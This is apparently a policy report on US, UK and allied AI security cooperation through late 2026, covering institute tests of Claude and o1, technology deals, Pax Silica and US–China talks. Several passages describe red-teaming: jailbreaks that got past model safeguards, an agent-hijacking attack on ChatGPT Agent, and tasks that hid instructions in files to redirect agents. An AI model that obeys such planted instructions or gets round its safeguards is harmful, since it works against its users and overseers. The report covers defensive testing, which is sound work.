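The two joint tests of late 2024 covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Both models are far behind those of 2026, so their scores now matter mostly as a record of what the institutes could measure. The table combines figures from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* with those in the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

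| Model and test | Institute | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Sonnet: "apprentice" hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Sonnet: improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Sonnet: software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| Sonnet: general reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
| o1: 40 public hacking challenges (Pass@10) | US | 45% | 35% |
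| o1: "non-expert" hacking tasks (Pass@10) | UK | 79% | 90% |
| o1: "apprentice" hacking tasks (Pass@10) | UK | 36% | 46% |

On the 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet trailed by one. For the last row, the o1 report's summary gives o1 a score of 46%, level with the best comparison model, but its detailed results give 36% more than once. The 36% figure is probably correct.

A bigger difficulty is that the upgraded Sonnet, the best comparison model in that row, scored 46% there but 36% on apprentice-level tasks in its own test a few weeks earlier. In both cases, UK AISI described a set of 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. A different scoring rule or a better-adjusted agent could explain the change. But one institute published two quite different scores for the same model within about a month, which suggests that comparing scores between countries would be hard.

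The biology tests used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without software tools, both models did worse than human experts in most categories. With tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about those sequences and o1 came close. When the American testers made some of o1's multiple-choice questions open-ended, its scores generally fell, which suggests it had been getting some answers by elimination. All these results come from the American tests, because UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings for either model.

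The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it answering harmful requests. The American team used publicly known jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safeguards), and most of them worked. The British team added private jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards. This was the closest the two teams came to checking each other's work, and their results agreed. The o1 test did not cover safeguards, and the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. That test involved more of the US government, with experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewing records of the hacking attempts.

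NIST's summary of the Sonnet test does not mention any changes Anthropic made because of it. The institutes published their results on November 19, four weeks after the model's release.

### The repairs of 2025

Better evidence of repairs comes from September 2025, when both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes the companies' security improvements to research CAISI did with the British institute.

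The two institutes seem to have worked on separate problems at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

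UK AISI spent the summer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or further training its classifiers (smaller models that screen for harmful content). By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user before they finished.

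US CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the classifiers that Anthropic used to protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness they found. Anthropic patched some directly. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Anthropic does not say which institute found which weakness.

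These are the most concrete results of any agreement in this field, but they have limits as evidence. The companies chose what to disclose and had an obvious interest in describing a problem found and solved. The British testers also knew things that real attackers would not, including details of how the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would otherwise have banned their accounts. Some of the flaws would therefore have been much harder for a criminal to find.

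It is also unclear how much the US–UK memorandum contributed. Each institute had its own agreement with each company and could have done most of this work without the other. The memorandum probably helped the institutes share methods and avoid duplicating effort, but neither company's account includes a fix that clearly depended on it.

### Who sees new American models first

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments took an interest, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But on September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations without letting UK AISI test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

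A second setback followed the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had nonetheless tested another recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. If the official was right, the policy may have been more about who tested first than about whether Britain could test at all.

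A test can still be much less useful when an agency runs it second. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that agencies that test a model after release miss the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch. Most of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 relied on access before launch.

British access had at least partly recovered by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was working with the US government and major developers, the newest sign of joint work. Narayan did not list all the models. The two governments published two joint reports in 2024 but do not appear to have published one on any 2026 model.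 Narayan was confident about access to the current generation, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Perhaps for that reason, Britain has also made agreements without the United States. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia for their institutes to share research and information on what advanced models can do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October it renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* lists common security standards and possible coordinated testing among the aims. British ministers deny that such agreements weaken ties with Washington. The agreements also can't replace those ties while American companies own the models that most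 need testing.

### The international network of institutes

The two institutes also belong to a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

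*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot around the time of the launch. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual performance and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Singapore led the second, in which members tried harmful requests in ten languages on two open-weight models. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI model that graded the answers.

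The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on hacking. The first part had 158 tasks, divided equally between fraud and leaks, in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked outright for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the user's request was innocent but risky or vague, such as to post a set of messages, one of which included a password.

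An agent passes by refusing a harmful request. If the request is innocent, the agent should ignore the hidden instruction and do the task, so it fails if it refuses because of that instruction. Two AI models judged the results, and human annotators then checked them. The institutes calculated a "discrepancy rate", the share of tasks on which the human and AI verdicts differed. If that rate is high in Telugu but low in English, for instance, an automatic test that looks reliable in English may not work in Telugu.

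The participants were more interested in how to run the tests than in how well the models did. They found that having a language model simulate the agent's tools gave inconsistent results, so they wrote the tools by hand. They also had to decide how much of a tool's code to translate. The report identifies the models, two agents and two judges, only as A to D, so readers cannot use it to choose a safer product or tell whether any of the four came from China.

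Nine of the network's members took part in this exercise, all except the United States, though the Australian government listed it among those attending the network's meeting that month. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), only three members ran the hacking tests. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and its staff are credited authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They argue that evaluators are independent only if they can choose, run and repeat tests without permission from whoever supplies the models and computers. By that standard, Britain was not fully independent in September 2026 either, despite its expertise.

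Since then the network has concentrated on written guidance for shared methods. After the San Diego meeting it published eight points of agreement, some fairly basic, such as that a test should have a clear objective. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members and companies had not agreed on how much testers should disclose or how flexible a template for their reports should be. The Paris signatories will have to settle both questions before they can keep their promise to publish findings in a standard format.

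The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. Some of its advice would make results from different countries easier to compare. For example, it advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules, though they may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. It also advises them to check automatic graders against human judgement and record each change they make to a test.

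The document leaves out attacks on safeguards, most issues specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. It therefore covers little of the kinds of testing that found the flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents are the network's next priority, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The United States was absent from the third exercise, but it remains a member of the network and has influenced this guidance. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's document builds mainly on a NIST draft about automated testing. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, but it evidently does not object to other countries adopting an American method. Several of the administration's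 technology deals with allies also mention the institutes.

### Guidance from allied cyber agencies

Cybersecurity agencies have cooperated on AI for slightly longer than the institutes. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's CISA published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. Agencies from 16 other countries, not including China or Russia, endorsed them. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They advise developers to consider likely attacks at the design stage, check the security of their suppliers, protect the model and its data, and plan for incidents.

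Smaller groups of agencies, mostly from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), have added more specific advice. Guidance from April 2024 is for organisations that deploy AI systems built by others. Guidance from May 2025 covers the data used to train and run AI, which an attacker might alter to change a model's behaviour. In December 2025, American and Australian agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in the control systems of infrastructure such as power plants. In June 2026, the Five Eyes partners jointly called on organisations to act on the rapidly changing cyber risks from AI, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

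The guidance is voluntary, and nobody publishes a record of who follows it. Much of it applies ordinary computer security practice to AI, which is useful to an organisation that has never thought about the subject but probably changes little at a leading developer. The one way it might affect rival states is by urging developers to protect their models' trained parameters, which could prevent a Chinese or Russian theft. This would be hard to document, since a company rarely knows which thefts it has prevented.

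### Testing without China

China belongs to neither the US–UK arrangement nor the network, and would be difficult to include in the most productive part of the work. To find flaws in 2025, UK AISI needed OpenAI's unreleased prototypes, details of how the company's defences worked, and versions of its models with certain safeguards removed. Anthropic gave government testers similar access. No American government is likely to give a Chinese institute this access, when even Britain, one of America's closest allies, had to wait in September 2026. Beijing would presumably be just as reluctant to share its own companies' models.

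The repairs are therefore limited to companies that cooperate. They make it harder for anyone, including hackers working for a rival state, to misuse ChatGPT or Claude. But someone they stop can switch to an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise, and remove its safeguards. CAISI tests Chinese models separately, but it can't make their developers fix the problems it finds.

These agreements and joint tests do not slow Chinese AI development or oblige Chinese developers to be more careful. The work is most likely to influence China through its published methods, since Chinese developers and regulators can read the network's guidance. For now, they would learn mostly how to run automated tests of a model's capabilities, and much less about how to find the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had to repair.

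## Technology deals and supply-chain declarations with allies

The joint tests make American models harder to misuse, but they do not keep chips or know-how from a rival. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has worked with allies to protect both, while also trying to sell them American AI. It signed technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, founded the supply-chain group Pax Silica, and backed a plan to spread AI in Asia through the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). The governments at Bletchley in 2023 worried about what advanced models might do. The newer texts are mostly about who supplies, buys or might steal AI, though a few clauses still concern the models themselves.

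### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain on September 18, 2025, Japan on October 28 and South Korea on October 29. AI is the most prominent field in each, alongside others such as quantum computing and 6G telecommunications. Michael Kratsios said in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that with the British deal the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack". A stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

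The White House published the full text of the British deal as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, and the Cabinet Office of Japan published the Japanese one as *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). Neither text legally binds the parties or commits them to spend money.

| Subject | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
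|---|---|---|---|
| AI exports | Both countries' chips, data centres and models | Also software, applications and standards | As with Japan, plus possible joint deals in other countries |
| Technology protection | No clause on enforcement | Enforce and strengthen existing measures | Enforce protection of compute |
| Standards | Best practices for measuring AI models | Best practices and compatible guidelines | Safety standards and shared measurement |
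| Research security | Joint threat analysis; persuade other allies to follow | Training for universities and industry; share practices with allies | Joint threat analysis; training for universities and industry |
| Government AI institutes | Study the most advanced models, exchange staff | Study advanced models and their uses in particular industries | Work together on measurement and standards |

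All three deals promote AI exports by both sides, but American companies will probably benefit more, since they design most of the leading chips and models. The Korean deal has the widest geographical reach. *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes an intention to explore joint export deals "across Asia and beyond". If such deals won over customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems, Chinese developers would lose revenue and users, which would only indirectly limit what they can build.

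The Japanese deal has the clause most likely to affect a rival's access to technology. The two governments intend to ensure "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" for critical technologies and to strengthen those measures, which they don't define but which presumably include export controls. Japan makes important chipmaking equipment and materials, so stricter Japanese enforcement could hurt Chinese chipmakers in a way that American rules alone could not. The Korean deal provides for enforcing protections on compute, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The British deal has no comparable clause, but Britain had already agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment screening in its May 2025 trade deal, which is summarised in the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet*.

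Research security means protecting universities, laboratories and companies from theft and covert foreign influence. Britain and the United States intend to analyse threats together and to lead other allies to adopt similarly strict practices. The deal with Japan is milder. It offers help to universities and industry but includes no joint threat analysis, and it refers to sharing practices with allies rather than leading them. Neither text specifies which research the parties want to protect, or from which countries.

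The change in the purpose of this cooperation is clearest in the clauses on the government AI institutes. The US and UK wrote their 2024 memorandum to test models for dangerous abilities. The 2025 deal continues the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI but describes its aim as "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff, which could help them find dangers. But the deal has no equivalent of the 2024 intention to run at least one joint test, and the British text uses the word "safety" only in the part about nuclear energy.

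The Japanese clause goes further in the same direction. It calls for "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute, and says the purpose of studying advanced models is to encourage people to use AI. An institute whose job is to increase adoption has less reason to publicise a bad result, although the aim is legitimate and tests run for that purpose can still reveal dangers. The Korean deal may be an exception, because its plans include safety standards, according to Digital Watch.

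### What happened to the British deal

The British deal was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on the trade deal of May 2025, and American officials decided there had not been enough progress. On December 16, 2025, Kratsios wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025). According to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), he cited the section of the memorandum that contains the condition. The United States could therefore stop work at once, without the notice required to end the deal, which is 180 days unless the parties agree on another date.

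Officials mentioned digital regulation and food standards among the disputes behind the pause, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* adds Britain's two per cent digital services tax, which raises roughly £800 million a year from American technology companies. None of these disputes was mainly about AI. A British official called the American tactics "hardball negotiating".

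Work partly resumed in February 2026. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* describes early talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. The Financial Times also reported that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that in August, after Trump threatened a 100% tariff, Britain indicated that it might reconsider the tax. But *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as back in negotiation but only partly revived, with talks on the tax and on British online safety rules still stalled in late October.

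The pause does not seem to have stopped AI model testing. The parties wrote that the 2025 deal would not affect existing agreements between them, so the 2024 memorandum remained in place, and UK AISI was working with the US government again by October 2026. Private investment was also formally separate from the deal. Kirkwood writes that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in data centres and other infrastructure.

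Even so, the episode suggests that the US government ranks this work below its trade goals. It suspended a technology partnership with one of its closest allies to gain leverage over food rules and taxes, which would be odd if officials thought the AI clauses were urgently needed to prevent a catastrophe. A more charitable reading is that they knew the important testing would continue anyway.

Japan avoided the problem because its deal took effect when it was signed. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out their own deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). Its subjects include AI and research security.

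### Pax Silica

On December 11, 2025, two months after its bilateral deals in Asia, the United States signed the multilateral Pax Silica Declaration. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, and Japan's ambassador signed it in Washington, as pictured in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025). The other founding signatories were Australia, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, according to VOA (2026).

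The signatories wanted to depend less on suppliers that might use their position as a threat. VOA reports that the State Department called this reducing "coercive dependencies" and said it did not mean to isolate any one country. China is still the obvious concern because it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. When India joined in February 2026, Helberg described the declaration as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

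The founding text also has commercial aims. In the copy on a Lithuanian government website, the signatories support a "shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" and want private companies to invest in more secure supply chains. The word "trusted" is important in all these texts, but none of them defines it. In context, it more likely means that a vendor comes from a friendly country than that its models have passed demanding safety tests.

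Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. A European Commission spokesman confirmed on June 25 that the EU had joined, according to RIA Novosti's *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department announced ten new signatories that week. Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also members by November.

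The same week, the State Department listed nearly three dozen countries that had signed a separate Pax Silica declaration on AI policy. According to MLex's summary, they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. It is the Pax Silica text that deals most directly with how governments should treat AI developers, and its main message is to avoid burdening them. A government could follow the declaration and still require safety tests, but demanding ones would be harder to defend.

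### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Tulsa Today reproduces the full text with the State Department's introduction. The signatories define what they want to protect and affirm that protecting it is "a shared endeavor". Their only new undertaking is to set up working groups.

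Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They do not appear to have done so by December 3, when *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), from the small American news site Bureaucracy Times, still listed ten signatories.

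The delay might be procedural, but there were signs of reluctance. Some EU members feared that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. In early December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told a conference in Paris that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She concluded that Europe should invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The declaration's signatories also want to reduce dependencies, but von der Leyen counts the United States among the suppliers Europe depends on too much.

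The Dutch signature would be especially valuable because the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced lithography machines that print circuits on chips, and no other company can supply a replacement. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has not signed either.

The first definition, of sensitive technologies, covers goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with their components and the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories. A refined mineral with no special military use could therefore count as sensitive, which may be part of what worried the Europeans.

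The word "acquisition" is also broad. Read literally, the definition covers theft and smuggling, which are already illegal, but also a hostile actor's lawful purchase of a technology or of the company that makes it. A government could most easily cite this part of the text to justify a new export control or a veto on a foreign takeover.

A technology can also qualify if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to economic and national security. A model's trained parameters would probably count as software or knowledge, so stealing them and using the model to plan a cyberattack would fit this description. But the signatories never mention AI models or use the word "safety" in the declaration.

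The second definition, **critical infrastructure**, covers the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on. Its examples are ports, terminals, transport and logistics networks, communications, energy supply and the digital platforms that coordinate them. These count as critical if disruption, "hostile control" or the exposure of their data would cause significant harm. The cause of the disruption doesn't matter, so a port shutdown accidentally caused by an AI agent would be as relevant as sabotage. The declaration would then be a reason to protect the port better, but it has no provision for testing the agent.

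The signatories do not define "hostile actors", and they name neither China nor Russia. They refer to "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", phrases Western governments often use to refer to China indirectly. Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟* treats China as the country with the most to lose.

Not naming China was practical because Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen four days later and several signatories do a great deal of business with China. But it also lets each government decide who is hostile. The United States might treat a large Chinese chip designer as hostile, while the United Arab Emirates applies the term only to criminals and terrorists, and both would be complying with the text. Beijing responded mildly in public, complaining about closed and exclusive groupings.

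The preamble contains the strongest practical language. In it, the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect technology and infrastructure, which repeats a point from the original Pax Silica Declaration. "Respective" means that each country enforces its own rules, so a signatory with weak export controls doesn't have to strengthen them. The ifeng article notes that there is no shared list of controlled technologies or binding system of export restrictions against China.

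In the declaration, the signatories agree only on what needs protecting and that they should protect it together. Some accounts make it sound firmer, though they may well reflect what the signatories hope for. Sky News Arabia presents the declaration's two definitions as obligations to protect the things defined. Israel's announcement, as relayed in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, describes preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central objective.

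The declaration has therefore not yet constrained China's AI development in any way outsiders can measure. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules the day after the signing, but it did not need the declaration to do so. Sky News Arabia cites a Wall Street Journal report that the declaration could create indirect obstacles for Chinese companies seeking finance or research partners in the signatory countries. That is plausible, and such obstacles would show up over the next year or two as rejected investments and cancelled projects.

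**The working groups.** The State Department's introduction lists five proposed groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI ("SI security and resilience", in the administration's vocabulary)

Officials at the San Francisco meeting discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. That would give them until about May 2027. The list is still a proposal, and the introduction does not include a chair, members or a detailed task for any group.

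Bureaucracy Times raises doubts about how the United States will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Better cargo checks could in principle catch smuggled chips, but the State Department does not explain whether that is what it means by a security hub or a safe harbor.

The group on security and resilience is the most likely to work on the models themselves. One sign of this is that Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, discussed "end-to-end security" for AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, at a session in San Francisco. Such security could include preventing theft of a model's parameters and protecting an AI agent from hidden instructions, which the international network of institutes has also tested. It would not necessarily include checking how a model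 behaves when nobody is attacking it.

### The Quad's AI Accelerator

Two days after the San Francisco signing, the leaders of the Quad, whose four countries had all signed the declaration, met in Manila. Their statement, the *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), endorses a "Super Intelligence Accelerator" that their foreign ministers had announced earlier in Atlanta. The accelerator is supposed to coordinate and fund "trusted" AI access, deployment and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific. The statement gives no budget, so it does not confirm the figure of more than $85 million associated with the scheme.

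The Accelerator seems to address a commercial problem. A poorer country in South-East Asia or the Pacific that wants AI may find a Chinese open-weight model and Chinese hardware cheaper than an American service, and a subsidy and some engineers could change that. Technical assistance might also include help with testing a system before a hospital or ministry relies on it, but the leaders don't mention testing and attach no safety condition to the funding.

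Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders express "grave concerns about economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions", presumably referring to China's limits on rare earth exports. The word "arbitrary" is necessary because the United States also restricts exports, and China would call those restrictions arbitrary too. The leaders also announced closer cooperation on cybersecurity and undersea cables, neither of which is specific to AI.

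Both November texts have a footnote on the term "Super Intelligence". The Quad leaders explain that in Australia, India and Japan the term refers to artificial intelligence, and the San Francisco signatories say the same for "some participants". US partners were evidently willing to sign documents containing the new term but not to adopt it.

### Whether these texts are about AI safety

"Security" in these documents can mean protection against dangerous models, theft, or suppliers cutting off deliveries. Sorting the provisions by the problem they address is more informative than counting how often the word appears.

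| Text | Accidents and misuse | Theft and smuggling | Supply and market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| British deal | Study of the most advanced models | Research security | Exports, AI infrastructure, pro-innovation policy |
| Japanese deal | Study of advanced models | Enforcement of protection measures, research security | Exports, compatible guidelines, wider adoption |
| Korean deal | Safety standards | Protection of compute, research security | Exports, including to other countries |
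| San Francisco Declaration | Misuse of sensitive technologies | Both definitions, cooperation on enforcement | Diversified supply, wider adoption |
| Quad statement | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | The Accelerator |

The last column has the most entries and the most concrete plans. The San Francisco Declaration is an exception, since its definitions center on theft and hostile control. Almost everything in the first column comes from the clauses about the institutes in the three bilateral deals. Two of those institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, already had a working partnership before the 2025 deal. No text in the table requires a developer to test a model before release, report an accident or withhold a model that fails.

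The administration would reply that secure supply and allied leadership are a form of safety. In the introduction to the San Francisco Declaration, the State Department argues that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" and that AI's benefits will last only as long as the supply chains that support it. The signatories add that economic security is fundamental to national security. American officials have not explained how secure supply and allied leadership would reduce the risks from AI models, but at least three explanations are reasonable.

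Preventing model theft is the most convincing safety reason for these agreements. The institutes spent months in 2025 helping OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could remove those safeguards, as users of open-weight models can, so preventing theft protects that work. The safety case for controlling chips is weaker because careful and careless developers can use them equally well, although keeping chips from a reckless developer would limit what that developer could train.

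A supporter could also argue that if hospitals and power companies in allied countries use models that CAISI and UK AISI have tested, more people benefit from each flaw the institutes find. This argument depends on the quality of the testing, and it is weaker because the deals don't limit export support to models that have passed a test.

The remaining argument is that keeping the best chips and models among the allies might give them time to be cautious. A country with a comfortable lead can delay a dangerous model, while a country that fears being overtaken may release it anyway. But the lead helps only if someone uses it that way. Trump's executive order of June 2026 leaves early government access to new models voluntary, and the Pax Silica declaration on AI policy, from the same month, favours growth over strict regulation. Neither suggests that the US government intends to use its lead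 to slow down.

The case against treating these as safety agreements is that a model can be dangerous even if every supplier in the chain is trustworthy. A model that an American company trains on lawfully bought chips in a well-guarded data centre can still escape its developer's control or help a customer make a weapon. The export clauses may even add to this kind of risk, because they are meant to put powerful systems to use in more places but don't require any check that the buyers can supervise them.

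Britain and Japan seem to regard the two problems as separate. Both signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and, less than a week later, the San Francisco Declaration. The United States signed only the San Francisco Declaration.

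## The dialogue with China and the AI incident channel

China takes no part in the joint tests or the supply-chain agreements, and it accepted only vague commitments in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. A more specific promise between the United States and China about the dangers of civilian AI would have to come from direct talks. The two governments held one such meeting under Biden, in Geneva, and resumed talks under Trump in 2026. The second attempt has gone further, with both governments announcing a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but by early December neither had confirmed that the channel works.

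### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

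Neither government announced a second round or explained why there wasn't one. The two sides seem to have had different priorities, with the Americans focused on the risks of advanced models and the Chinese also wanting to discuss US restrictions on chip exports to China. The timing was also bad, because an American election was six months away. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they did so at a summit rather than through the Geneva dialogue. Trump ended Biden's AI policies when he took office, and the Geneva talks had produced no text, date for another meeting or standing body for his administration to continue.

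### The road to the Washington summit

This time the process began with the presidents, who agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue. Little was visible for months. According to *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked on September 7 about reports that talks were only weeks away, and she confirmed only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

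On September 20 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. If the controls contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks, leaving them out was sensible, but it didn't resolve China's objection to them. In November China Daily welcomed the dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

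China's Commerce Ministry announced on September 24 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI within their regular trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to National Business Daily's *商务部* (2026). The Geneva meeting came earlier, so "first" is accurate only for talks under the trade mechanism.

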